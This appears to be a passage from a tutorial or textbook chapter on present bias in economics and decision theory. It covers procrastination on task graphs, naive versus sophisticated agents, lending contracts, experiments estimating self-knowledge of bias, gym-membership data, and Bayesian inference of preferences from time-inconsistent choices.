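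Kleinberg and Oren show that 1/β is also the largest factor by which a naive agent's step can raise the minimum remaining cost. On a graph with n nodes, the agent's total cost is therefore at most (1/β)^(n−2) times the minimum.

Large losses also require the graph to contain a fan like the one in the delay example, which has a chain of days and an edge from each day to the goal. Kleinberg and Oren prove that if an agent's loss is exponential in the size of the graph, the graph must contain a large fan, though we may have to ignore the direction of the edges, delete some of them and merge some neighbouring nodes to see it. Tang and colleagues later showed that if the agent's cost is more than (1/β)^(k−2) times the minimum, there is a fan whose chain has k nodes. For β = 1/2 and a cost 58 times the minimum, k is at least 7. Someone designing a long task can therefore prevent the worst losses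 by limiting how many times people can put off the same thing, for instance by setting intermediate deadlines.

People differ in β, but these differences produce relatively few kinds of behaviour. The number of routes through a graph can be exponential in the number of nodes, yet across all values of β, naive agents follow no more routes than there are edges. As β rises from 0 to 1, the route changes only at certain values, and each time it changes, at least one edge on the old route is never used by any agent with a higher β.

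### Removing options

Losing an option can help a naive agent, though it never helps an agent with consistent preferences. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 1/2 who must complete two projects in a three-week course for a reward of 16. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4 and a week with two takes 9. In week 1 the student plans to do one project in each of the remaining weeks. In week 2, doing one project now and one later seems to take 4 + 4/2 = 6, while leaving both until week 3 seems to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so the student leaves both. In week 3 the two projects would take 9 and the discounted reward is only 8, so the student drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of week 2, the student does one then and the other in week 3, and gains 16 − 9 = 7.

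Sometimes the agent needs an option that it will never take. Kleinberg and Oren compare this to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert violinist, and ends up as a contented amateur. Suppose β = 1/2, lessons cost 15 to begin with, and the reward at the end is 72, which is worth 36 in advance. After the first lessons there are two ways to go on:

| Way to go on | Costs | Whole route as seen from the start | Remainder as seen after the first lessons |
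|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 35, then 5 | 15 + 20 = 35 | 35 + 2.5 = 37.5 |
| Casual | 10, then 35 | 15 + 22.5 = 37.5 | 10 + 17.5 = 27.5 |

The naive agent starts because the serious route looks worth 36. It then finds that route too hard, switches to the casual one and finishes, since the last cost of 35 is below 36. It gains 72 − 60 = 12. It would not have started without the serious route or finished without the casual one. A sophisticated agent would foresee the switch and never start.

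Working out which options to remove is hard in general. Two groups of researchers have shown that deciding whether any removal will get the agent to its goal is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for large graphs.

### What foresight guarantees

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than 1/β times the minimum, however large the graph. With β = 1/2, its cost is at most double the minimum.

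The proof works backwards from the goal. We can treat the agent as counting the next edge at 1/β times its cost and later edges in full, since this gives the same ranking of routes. Suppose the guarantee holds from every later node. If the agent took the first step of the cheapest route, it would count that step at 1/β times its cost and correctly expect the rest to cost at most 1/β times the minimum. Its counted total would therefore be at most 1/β times the minimum. The agent's actual choice has a counted total no higher than this, and its real cost is never more than its counted total.

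The guarantee holds only if the agent does not underestimate its present bias. If it overestimates the bias, its total cost is at most 1/β′ times the minimum, where β′ is the value of β it expects to have. If it underestimates the bias even slightly, it can do as badly as a naive agent. Suppose β is 0.5, the agent expects 0.6, and the cost of finishing grows by a factor of 1.9 a day. Each day the agent prefers to wait, because 0.5 × 1.9 is less than 1, and expects to finish the next day, because 0.6 × 1.9 is more than 1. After ten delays, the cost of finishing is over 600 times what it was at the start.

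Naive agents have the better guarantee when they are collecting rewards. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always gets at least β times the highest possible total, while a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share. Here is what both agents do with β = 1/2 and an amount that grows as 1.5^i until day 10:

| | Best possible | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to pay once | 1 | 57.7 | 1 |
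| Reward to collect once | 57.7 | 38.4 | 1 |

The sophisticated agent takes the reward on day 0 because it expects to give in on every later day. It can avoid this by making it impossible to collect on day 9. On day 8 it will then prefer to wait for day 10, since 1.5² × 0.5 is more than 1. Knowing this, it will also wait on every earlier day.

### A bias that varies from day to day

All these agents have the same β every day, which is partly why they wait until the last possible moment. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) studies naive agents whose bias is redrawn at random each day. In one example, a student has no present bias on a third of days and β = 1/3 on the rest, and the effort a piece of homework takes doubles daily. The student does the homework on the first day without present bias, which more often than not is one of the first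 two days. But if ten delays are possible, the expected effort is still about 34 times the minimum, because the student has a 1.7% chance of delaying all ten times and then needing 1,024 times the minimum effort.

Gravin and colleagues give a test for whether such losses can grow exponentially. For each number b of at least 1, they multiply b by the probability that 1/β on a given day is strictly greater than b. They call the highest product z. If the cost of finishing grows by a factor of b each day and the agent waits only when its bias is large enough, the expected cost of the delays is multiplied by at most z a day. Over n days, the agent's expected cost is at most 1 + z + z² + … + z^(n−1) times the minimum.

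| Daily value of 1/β | z | Worst expected cost, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 1 to 3, equally likely | 1.125 | grows as 1.125^n |
| Anywhere from 1 to 2, equally likely | 1 | at most n |
| 1 on half of days, otherwise 1 plus the size of a standard normal draw | 0.51 | at most 2.03 |

How much a naive agent loses depends on the task as much as on the bias. If the minimum cost of finishing never rises above its starting value, the agent's total cost over n days is at most n times that starting minimum, whatever its biases. For example, someone who skis every weekend might rent skis for 0.2 a time or buy them for 1. With a constant β of 1/3, they rent for a whole season of 20 weekends and pay 4. With the student's variable bias, they buy on the first good weekend and pay about 1.4 on average. Most everyday procrastination is probably closer to this example than to the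 exponential ones, since putting off a purchase or a form usually adds a steady cost.

### Swapping payments back and forth

Other people can also profit from a naive agent's reversals. Suppose the agent from the $100 or $110 example, with k = 1, is due to receive $100 on day 30. On day 0 a trader offers to exchange this for $110 on day 31. As before, the agent will pay up to about $0.21 for the later payment. On day 30 the trader offers to swap back. The agent now values the $110 at $55, so it will pay up to $45 to get the $100 immediately. After both trades, the agent has its original $100 payment but has paid up to about $45.21 in fees, and the trader has no further obligations.

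The trader has to know that the agent will change its mind, and roughly when. On day 29 the agent would pay only about $13 to swap back. If k turns out to be below 0.1, the agent keeps the $110 and the trader loses nearly $10. The agent must also be unable to borrow, as the original example assumed.

A sophisticated agent that expects the second offer refuses the first. It knows that accepting would leave it with $55 instead of $100 at the end of day 30, so it would need to be paid at least $45/31, or about $1.45, on day 0 to agree to the swap. A precommitted agent pays for the first swap, refuses the second and receives its $110.

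The $45 comes from an unrealistically steep discount curve. With β = 0.9 and δ = 1, the agent will pay up to $9 for the first swap and $1 for the second, or $10 in total. The trader can do this only once with each pair of payments, and an agent that loses money this way every month may begin to notice.

### Contracts for naive customers

A lender can build a similar reversal into a single contract. Suppose a customer with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 is considering a $100 holiday that they value at $60. A lender will pay for it now, and the customer can repay either $71 next month or $100 the month after. When signing, the customer gives both months the same weight, so they plan to repay $71. They discount this to 0.7 × $71, or about $50, so the holiday seems worth having. A month later, they compare $71 now with 0.7 × $100 = $70, and put off paying. A customer who foresaw this would have counted the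 cost as $70, which is more than the holiday is worth to them, and turned it down.

The lender breaks even on this loan if its funds cost nothing. Competition does not protect the customer, because lenders compete by improving the early repayment option, which the customer will not use. The customer has lost 40 by the long-run standard.

In studying such contracts, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) and others since have assumed that firms correctly predict their customers' behaviour while the customers do not. This is plausible because a firm has dealt with many similar people. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) analysed competitive lending to people with present bias. They found that lenders offer cheap early repayment, but borrowers repay late and pay a penalty. They also found that, by the long-run standard, people borrow too much and repay too late.

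A recent draft, *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* by Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), derives similar contracts from consistent preferences. In the model, the customer's discount factor is drawn at random each period, and the customer knows in advance that it will change. The customer plans what to do after each possible draw and carries out the plan. Lenders cannot see the draw, so they offer a choice between generous terms with later consumption and worse terms with earlier consumption. Impatient customers choose the worse terms. The delay in the generous option helps the lender by discouraging impatient customers from taking it.

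In the version of the model closest to the earlier work, the customer expects to be patient some of the time but never is. In the fully naive case, the customer is certain of being patient. But Chatterjee and Garrett find that impatient customers still get earlier consumption on worse terms when customers correctly judge how likely they are to be patient. Heidhues and Kőszegi had expected a model without present bias to produce roughly the opposite kind of contract.

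The two explanations have different policy implications. If customers are naive, limiting the penalties for late repayment may help them. If they discount at random and know the odds, Chatterjee and Garrett show that a regulator who faces the same constraints as the lenders cannot make customers better off. Contracts in their model often delay consumption too much, whereas Heidhues and Kőszegi found that borrowers consume too early.

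Late fees and cheap early repayment are therefore weak evidence that a lender's customers are naive. Comparing when customers say they expect to repay with when they actually do would be more informative. Customers who know how likely they are to repay late will be right on average, while naive ones will repay late more often than they predicted.

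## Whether people are naive about their own future choices

The holiday loan attracts a customer only if they misjudge what they will do when repayment falls due. To test whether people make this mistake, researchers have to measure both how present-biased people are and how present-biased they expect to be. Experiments with tedious work mostly put the average β between 0.7 and 0.9. Two of these experiments found that participants foresaw almost none of their present bias, but a more recent one found that they foresaw a good deal of it.

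### Partial naivety

O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person by their true bias β and by β′, the value of β that the person expects to have in future. A sophisticated person has β′ = β, and a fully naive one has β′ = 1. A partially naive person is in between:

β < β′ < 1

O'Donoghue and Rabin require such a person to hold the same belief about a given future situation whenever the person thinks about it. Without this rule, someone could find a new reason each morning to believe that tomorrow will be different, and delay in the model would come from inconsistent beliefs instead of from misjudging their own bias.

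We can express self-knowledge as the share of the bias that the person foresees, (1 − β′)/(1 − β). If β = 0.8 and β′ = 0.9, the person foresees half of the bias.

### Measuring the bias and the belief

Suppose a worker types lines of text for a wage of w per line, paid some weeks later, and each line is more tedious than the one before. If the worker decides a week ahead how much to type, both the tedium and the pay are in the future, so β multiplies both and cancels. The worker plans to type until the tedium of the next line would equal w. On the day, the tedium is immediate and only the pay is multiplied by β, so the worker stops when the tedium of the next line would equal βw. Present bias therefore has the same effect as a pay cut from w to βw that applies only on the day. A worker who predicts this choice in advance expects a cut to β′w.

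If the tedium of typing another line is proportional to the number of lines already typed, a worker with β = 0.8 and β′ = 0.9 who would choose 100 lines in advance will predict typing 90 and actually type 80. Experimenters can infer β from the difference between 100 and 80, and how much of the bias the worker failed to foresee from the difference between 90 and 80. If tedium rises faster, the same β reduces the number of lines typed by less. Experimenters therefore offer several wages and use workers' responses to estimate how steeply tedium rises.

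People may predict their future choices carelessly if accuracy earns them nothing. But if the reward is large, they can use the prediction to commit themselves, by predicting that they will type 90 lines and then typing 90 to collect the bonus. Cerrone et al. (2026) offered 20 pence for one randomly chosen prediction if it was close enough.

Besides naivety about present bias, Ericson and Laibson list poor memory and overconfidence about how much effort a task takes as reasons why people underestimate their procrastination. People who underestimate how tedious a task is will also agree to too much work in advance, which makes β look lower than it is. Practicing the task beforehand reduces this error but may not remove it.

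### Why choices over money are a poor test

Many experiments have asked people to choose between dated payments, like the $100 and the $110. Such choices reveal time preferences only if the person is short of cash, and O'Donoghue and Rabin think few subjects are short enough. Yet many subjects turn down the more valuable payment, and O'Donoghue and Rabin consider it an open question why.

Subjects may also doubt that a later payment will arrive, or expect it to be more trouble to collect. Some experimenters deal with this by delaying both payments. But if present bias is a bias towards now, the delay removes that bias too.

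Present bias can lead people to receive money later. For example, a naive person who keeps putting off the paperwork for a better savings plan also delays the returns. Someone who applied discounting directly to the payments would mistakenly conclude that this person is patient.

In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) had the same people divide amounts of money and amounts of effort between two dates. They estimated β at 0.99 for money, which is not statistically different from 1, and at 0.89 for effort, which is significantly below 1. Cerrone et al. cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer of experiments in which people split a budget between dates. The effort studies showed significant present bias on average, while the money studies often showed none.

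Effort experiments may understate present bias. Experimenters usually ask many questions and then carry out one answer at random, so no single choice is certain to count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to be carried out. This is one draft paper, but if the result holds up, most published estimates are too low for people who know they must start work in a minute.

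### Predicted and actual work

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 people for seven weeks. They chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, immediately or on later dates, and predicted some of their later choices. The participants wanted to do 10–12% less work in the present than on any future date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin conclude that the participants understood at most 24% of their present bias.

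The data are consistent with participants foreseeing at most 24% of their bias. If β is 0.83, that limit corresponds to a β′ of about 0.96. A participant who would accept 100 tasks in advance would predict doing 97 or 98 on the day, but do about 89. Augenblick and Rabin's direct estimates of β′ were 1.00 to 1.01, which means complete naivety.

They also found that people wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when asked just after working than when asked just before. Tiredness can change an answer about as much as present bias does, so for a fair comparison, the questions have to come at the same point in each session.

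Fedyk (2024) used a similar design and also asked participants about other people. According to Cerrone et al., she estimated β at 0.82 to 0.86. Participants expected a β of 1.03 to 1.05 for themselves but 0.87 for others, which is close to her estimate. People apparently know that others will do less than they plan, but do not apply this knowledge to themselves.

In an online experiment over three consecutive days, Cerrone et al. found that participants were better at predicting their own choices. Participants chose how many jobs to do for between 1 and 9 pence each. The first job was to type one string of characters, and each further job took one more string than the last. Participants agreed to type 4.17 more strings (about 14%) when the work was for a future day than when it was for the same day, and predicted a difference of 3.09.

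| Experiment | Estimated β | Expected β′ |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues, effort | 0.89 | – |
| Augenblick and colleagues, money | 0.99 | – |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Fedyk | 0.82–0.86 | 1.03–1.05 |
| Cerrone et al., effort | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Cerrone et al., money | 0.93–1.09 | 0.95–1.04 |

The effort figures from Cerrone et al. imply that people foresee roughly 60% of their bias, but the estimates are imprecise. The difference between β and β′ is not statistically significant, so the participants might have been fully sophisticated. When effort and money are estimated separately, β′ is not significantly different from 1 either, though the simpler comparison of predicted choices suggests that people foresaw some bias.

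Another concern is that only 80 of the 138 people who started are in the main analysis. Cerrone et al. left out those who most often broke certain rules of sensible choice, one of which was to accept at least as much work for a later day as for an earlier one. People who like to get unpleasant work over with break this rule, so the exclusions probably make the remaining group look more present-biased than people in general.

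Cerrone et al. suggest two reasons why their participants predicted better than those in the earlier experiments. They predicted a day ahead instead of a week, which is easier. And Fedyk asked for predictions immediately after people had chosen how much work to do in the future, which may have moved the predictions closer to those choices and made people look more naive. The second reason does not obviously apply to Augenblick and Rabin, who reminded participants of their predictions before the final choice. If anything, a reminder should bring behaviour closer to the prediction and make people look more sophisticated.

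Cerrone et al. also object that the two earlier experiments assumed the same bias over effort and over money. In both, the pay always came later, so a person's choice on the day of the work depended on how they weighted later pay. Cerrone et al. instead paid everyone on the third evening, so choices made that day brought money the same day. This made almost no difference to how much people worked. They conclude that there is little or no present bias over money, but people may still give future rewards less than full weight. A few pence paid tonight will usually be spent later, so the reward may get the weight β whenever the money arrives. In that case the earlier experiments were right to assume a single β, and the objection does not affect their estimates.

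Individuals vary more than the averages suggest. Cerrone et al. could estimate both actual and expected bias for 77 people. Of these, 39 were present-biased over effort and expected to be, while another 20 preferred to do more work immediately than later and expected that too. The correlation between actual and expected bias was 0.77, compared with 0.24 to 0.28 in Augenblick and Rabin's data. The higher correlation may be partly an artefact, because both of a person's estimates rest on many of the same choices, so an erratic answer can move both in the same direction.

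### Paying for unused gym visits

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, used records of every visit by 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. At the two more expensive clubs, people could buy a monthly membership, usually for $70 to $85, or pay $100 for ten visits. Members who paid the full monthly price spent an average of about $75 a month over their first six months. At that price, a membership saves money only for someone who goes at least eight times a month. These members went 4.36 times a month on average, at $17.27 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money with the ten-visit pass, and over a whole membership the average loss was $614 out of $1,423 paid.

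DellaVigna and Malmendier also surveyed 48 people in a California shopping mall. Those who used a gym expected to go 9.50 times in the next month. The members in the club records averaged 4.17 visits a month. These were different people in different states, so the comparison does not show that any individual's forecast was wrong. But the clubs' attendance figures varied little by age, sex or club, and gym users near the mall probably did not go twice as often as those members.

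In the same survey, respondents imagined expecting to go five times a month and chose between a $70 membership and the ten-visit pass. Thirty preferred the pass. The other 18 chose to pay $70 for visits that would have cost $50 with the pass, even though the question had given them a realistic forecast. So some of the overpayment at the clubs might have occurred even if every member had predicted their attendance correctly.

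A sophisticated member has a reason to overpay, because a monthly membership makes each extra visit free and so removes one excuse for staying at home. This could explain the $17.27, and pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, but neither explains the mistaken forecasts. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation, either about future self-control or about how easy it will be to fit in visits. Only the first is naivety about present bias, and their data do not separate the two.

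People may predict their own choices better in some settings than in others. Allcott and co-authors found that smartphone users were only partly aware of their self-control problems, but reported that payday borrowers came closer to correctly predicting whether they would borrow again.

### Whether wanting commitment shows self-knowledge

Economists have often treated any demand for commitment as evidence of sophistication, because sophisticated people may pay to restrict their own future choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin give several reasons for caution. Some restrictions have other benefits. For example, savings that people cannot withdraw often earn more interest, so a naive saver who does not expect to need the money will choose them too. Someone who buys snacks in small packets may be guarding against overeating, or may expect each time not to want many. People might also commit themselves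 to a future pleasure because they enjoy looking forward to it.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested the inference by offering people contracts for going to the gym more and contracts for going less. A person would have little reason to want both. Many of those who took up the first kind also took up the second, which suggests that some people were misjudging what the contracts were worth to them, or agreeing to whatever was offered. Such errors can produce a lot of demand. For example, if a contract is worth −$5 to everyone, and people misjudge its value by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of $10, about 31% will accept it.

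Carrera and colleagues also found that making people more aware of their inconsistency can reduce the demand for commitment. Partial naivety can explain this, though it would be odd if demand came from self-knowledge. Suppose going to the gym takes 10 units of effort now and brings a benefit of 15 later. A person with β = 0.6 values the benefit at 9 on the day and stays at home. If they believe their β is β′ = 0.64, they expect to value it at 9.6, so they correctly predict that they will stay at home and would like something to make them go. They are offered a contract that fines them 1, also paid later, for staying at home. Going would then be worth 16 later, which they expect to value at 10.24, so they sign. On the day they value it at only 9.6, so they stay at home and pay the fine. If they had known that their β was 0.6, they would have foreseen this and declined the contract.

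| | Expects to value going at | Accepts the fine? | Really values going at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully naive, β′ = 1 | 16 | sees no need | 9 without the fine | stays at home |
| Partially naive, β′ = 0.64 | 10.24 | yes | 9.6 | stays at home and pays |
| Sophisticated, β′ = 0.6 | 9.6 | no | 9 without the fine | stays at home |

The partially naive person foresees 90% of their bias and is the only one of the three who loses money. If someone told them their true β, they would turn the contract down. With a fine of 2, going would be worth 0.6 × 17 = 10.2 on the day, and both the partially naive person and the sophisticated one would accept the contract and go. Accepting a contract with no other attraction can therefore show that a person expects some bias, but not that they know how much.

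People also often refuse commitment. Ericson and Laibson ask why markets sell so little of it, and why people usually pay so little for it even in experiments designed to measure the demand. Naivety could explain this, but so could a wish to keep options open.

Cerrone et al. describe a better test, from Ahn and colleagues (2019). The experimenter offers a person a binding commitment to exactly the choices they would make anyway. A sophisticated person is indifferent to the offer, while a naive person would rather remain free to choose, because they expect to make better choices than those. For example, a gym member who expects to go nine times a month but would actually go four times would object to a contract that held them to four.

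### Whether experience removes naivety

O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that people learn much from their mistakes. They point to people who predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet, give up smoking or write a referee report tomorrow. Neither an exponential discounter nor a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter would keep making this prediction. The example comes from everyday observation, not data, but it is hard to reconcile with quick learning.

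One reason may be that people can learn little about the cause of a failure from a single instance. Someone who skips the gym on a wet evening can blame the rain, and only a record of many evenings would show that the weather made little difference. People do not always remember such a record accurately. Cerrone et al. cite a 2023 study by Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky, who found that people who overstated their past attendance were also less aware of their time inconsistency. Watching others does not seem to help much either, since Fedyk's participants judged other people's bias well but their own badly.

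The gym records offer some evidence of learning. Annual members paying full price averaged 4.36 visits a month in their first year. Those who stayed on averaged 5.98 in their second, mainly because people who rarely went had let their memberships lapse. Many of these people had presumably noticed how seldom they went, but they did not have to cancel, since an annual membership ended by itself.

A monthly membership continued until the member cancelled it. Monthly members who eventually cancelled did so an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit, and paid $187 for the time they didn't use. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a person without present bias who had stopped going would cancel within about four days. Monthly members were also 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months, even though they had paid extra for the right to leave at any time. Some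 had probably forgotten that they were still paying. Others may have learned that they would not go to the gym, but not that they would also put off cancelling.

Telling people about self-control problems can change what they choose. Barcellos and Carvalho (2012), in *Self-Control Awareness and Intertemporal Choice Behavior*, gave this information to a randomly chosen group, then asked everyone to divide $500 between an earlier payment and a later one with interest. The informed group chose later payments that were 8–16% larger. But the experiment used money, and participants may have inferred from the lesson which answer the experimenters approved of. Saving more after the lesson also doesn't show that people had become better at predicting their own behaviour.

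Payday borrowers may be closer to sophisticated because they face the same decision repeatedly, with a clear and costly outcome each time. A person who writes one dissertation or chooses one pension plan doesn't get that practice.

### When the fully naive model is close enough

Partial self-knowledge often makes no difference to what people do. Consider a chore with no deadline that costs 100 units of effort once and then brings a benefit of 1 a day, with δ = 1. A person would rather do it today than D days from now only if

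βD ≥ 100(1 − β)

With Augenblick and Rabin's β of 0.83, the person prefers any delay of up to 20 days to starting the chore now. If β′ is 0.96, the most self-knowledge that Augenblick and Rabin's estimates allow, the person expects their future self to accept a delay of no more than four days. They therefore believe that if they put the chore off today, they will have done it within five days. That delay is acceptable to them, so they put it off. They reason the same way every day and never do the chore, just like a fully naive person.

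The person still never does the chore if they have the greater self-knowledge that Cerrone et al. found. With β = 0.7 and β′ = 0.8, they accept delays of up to 42 days and always expect to do the chore within 25, so they keep putting it off. They would avoid endless delay only if β′ were below about 0.704.

When there is a deadline, a small increase in self-knowledge can change behaviour a lot. With a free cinema ticket and β = 1/2, the fully naive agent went in week 3 and the sophisticated one went in week 1. A partially naive agent also goes in week 3 if its β′ is above 8/13 (about 0.615), because it expects to hold out that week for the Depp film. With a lower β′, it expects to give in in week 3, works backwards from there, and goes in week 1. The agent switches when it foresees about 77% of its bias, which is more than the average in any of these experiments, though some individuals probably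 foresee that much.

The fully naive model is therefore a reasonable approximation for open-ended chores and for many tasks with deadlines. It fails for anything people buy to control themselves, since a fully naive person never pays for a restriction. Modeling penalties for early withdrawal or fines for missing the gym requires a β′ below 1, and may require a precise value. In the gym example, a person with β′ = 0.64 would accept a fine of 1 and lose money, while a person with β′ = 0.62 would turn it down.

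## Inferring values from a naive agent's choices

So far we have predicted an agent's choices from its utilities. In value inference, we instead infer its utilities from the choices we observe. This needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule that turns utilities into choices. If the agent is naive and the model leaves that out, the inferred utilities can be badly wrong even with plenty of data.

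### An unused gym membership

Suppose we know everything about the agent in the gym example except b, the benefit it gets the day after exercising. Buying the membership still costs 1, exercising still costs 16, and k is 1. If the agent makes no errors, its behaviour tells us this about b:

| The agent | Naive, k = 1 | Sophisticated, k = 1 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes straight home | below 27 | below 32 | below 17 |
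| buys and exercises | above 32 | above 32 | above 17 |
| buys and goes home | 27 to 32 | impossible | impossible |

If a naive agent buys a membership and doesn't use it, its b must be between 27 and 32. An error-free sophisticated agent or exponential discounter never buys a membership and then leaves it unused.

The model also matters when the agent does nothing odd. If it goes straight home, a researcher who assumes no discounting will conclude that exercise is worth less than 17 to it. But a sophisticated agent might go home even if exercise is worth 31 to it, because it knows it would not use the membership.

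If we don't know k, one unused membership tells us much less. The agent buys and then skips if

(1 + 2k)(1 + 16/(1 + k)) < b < 16(1 + k)

With k = 0.5, this leaves only values of b from 23.3 to 24, and with k = 2 it leaves values from 31.7 to 48. No benefit fits if k is below about 0.395. The behaviour therefore rules out mild discounting, but it doesn't determine b and k separately. The larger the benefit, the steeper the discount curve must be to explain why the agent stayed at home.

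### Allowing for mistakes

People do make errors, so a usable model has to give every action some probability. Bayes' rule then tells us how far to believe each explanation:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ stands for whatever we don't know about the agent, and the prior P(θ) is our belief about θ before seeing any actions. To get P(actions | θ), we run the behavioural model forwards for each possible θ and note how often it produces the actions we saw. We then multiply by the prior and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

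Suppose b is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, with equal prior probability, and the agent chooses by softmax with α = 1. The naive agent with b = 30 buys a membership 68% of the time and, after buying one, skips the gym 73% of the time, so it does both 50% of the time. Repeating this calculation for the other values of b gives the naive columns below. The last two columns come from a model in which the agent does not discount and errs only at random.

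| Benefit b | Prior | Naive, one unused membership | Naive, three | Error only, one | Error only, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 26% | 12% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 20% | 22% | 7% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 30 | 20% | 50% | 82% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40 | 20% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If a model allows only random error, either buying the membership or skipping the gym must be a mistake. The agent loses 1 unit by mistakenly buying a membership, but would lose 14 units by mistakenly skipping the gym if b were 30. Softmax makes small mistakes far more likely than large ones, so the model implies that the purchase was the mistake and that the agent doesn't care much about exercise. More data makes this inference worse. If b is really 30, the probability that the error-only model assigns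 to that value falls from one in five in the prior to about three in a million after a single membership.

We can also use the data to compare the models. If we initially consider the agent equally likely to be naive or error-prone, the probability that it is naive rises to 78% after one unused membership and 89% after three. Averaged over both models, b = 10 is still slightly more probable than b = 30 after one membership (41% against 39%), but after three, b = 30 has a probability of 73%. The figures for three memberships assume that the agent learns nothing from the first two.

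An error-only model can partly account for buying and then skipping if we assume more error. With α = 0.2 and a benefit of zero, an agent buys and then skips about 40% of the time. But it would also turn down a free gift worth 5 units about 27% of the time, so we can usually rule out this explanation by watching the agent make some easier choices.

### A walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues make this kind of inference when much more is unknown. Their agent walks around a grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. An observer sees the agent's route but does not know what the agent likes or how it plans.

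Each restaurant has two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later. This makes it possible to describe food that is pleasant to eat and that the agent regrets afterwards. Say a doughnut gives 10 and then −6, while the café gives 2 and then 8 and is three steps beyond the doughnut shop. With k = 1, the values are:

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
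| 4 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 7.00 | 2.10 |

The naive agent sets out for the café but changes its mind three steps from the doughnut shop. If each restaurant instead gave all its utility on arrival (4 for the doughnut and 10 for the café), the agent would keep heading for the café until it reached the doughnut shop's door. The doughnut's delayed negative utility therefore makes it more tempting, because the agent discounts that negative utility more than the positive utility.

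Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five unknowns: its utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its k, its α, and its type (non-discounting, naive or sophisticated). The priors are independent and uniform over limited ranges. They discretize the continuous quantities, run the planning recursion for every combination of values, and apply Bayes' rule. This gives a joint distribution over all five unknowns, which shows how likely each value is and which values tend to occur together.

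Alice walked towards the café but ended up in the second doughnut shop, although the first was closer to where she started. If the two shops are identical and she knows the area, this route is a poor one whatever she prefers. She would have gone to the nearer shop if she wanted doughnuts, and kept walking if she wanted the café. The model can explain the route only by a great deal of random error or by naivety. If Alice is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past them. Her route therefore sets a lower and an upper limit on how much more she values the café, like the 27 and 32 in the gym example.

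Beth took the long way round to the café. She may be sophisticated and avoiding the doughnuts, or she may be making errors. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth might not have known, she may also have been heading for noodles and settled for the café. Her utility for noodles and her belief that the shop was open can only be judged together. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she thought the shop was open, but we can't tell from it whether she likes them if she knew the shop was closed. Her discount rate k and her utility for the café must also be judged together, because if she valued the café very highly and discounted only mildly, she could have taken the short route without any danger of giving in to the doughnuts.

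In the last example, the agent makes three trips, eating doughnuts on two of them and taking Beth's detour to the café on the other. A count of visits suggests that the agent prefers doughnuts, and so does the model when Evans and colleagues remove time inconsistency from it. Without time inconsistency, the model can explain the detour only as error, which also makes its predictions of the agent's next choice very uncertain. With time inconsistency included, the model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

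That number depends on the priors, and it rises if high levels of error are less likely to begin with. The naive half of the model contributes little to it, because a naive agent sees no reason to avoid the doughnut shop. The detour is evidence because the agent might be sophisticated.

### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested these inferences by showing similar routes to people and asking what they made of them.

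In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the agent was familiar with the area, and they had already seen it go to the café twice. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. Wanting variety, or simply liking doughnuts or a long walk, scored lower. The earlier visits had already suggested what the agent preferred, so this experiment mostly tests whether people find temptation a natural explanation.

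In the second experiment, people saw no earlier trips, did not know what the agent knew, and wrote explanations in their own words, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. Evans and colleagues sorted the explanations into categories and compared them with the model's. People and the model agreed on the three leading explanations for each route, but time inconsistency ranked below false beliefs (Alice did not know that the nearer doughnut shop was open) and plain preferences (she likes the second shop's doughnuts better).

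The model ranks time inconsistency lower because it explains the behaviour only for a narrow range of utilities. The same is true in the gym example. If b could be anything from 0 to 60 with equal probability, an error-free naive agent would buy a membership and then skip the gym in only one case in twelve. Because time inconsistency predicts this behaviour so rarely, a single observation adds little support for it, but repeated observations add a lot.

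In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and said whether the agent preferred the café or the doughnuts. The café got 54%, close to the model's 0.59. Evans and colleagues report a majority for the café, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points. That interval already includes 50%, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a wider one, about plus or minus 14 points. The result is compatible with people guessing, but it shows that many people don't just count visits, since a count would have favoured the doughnuts two to one.

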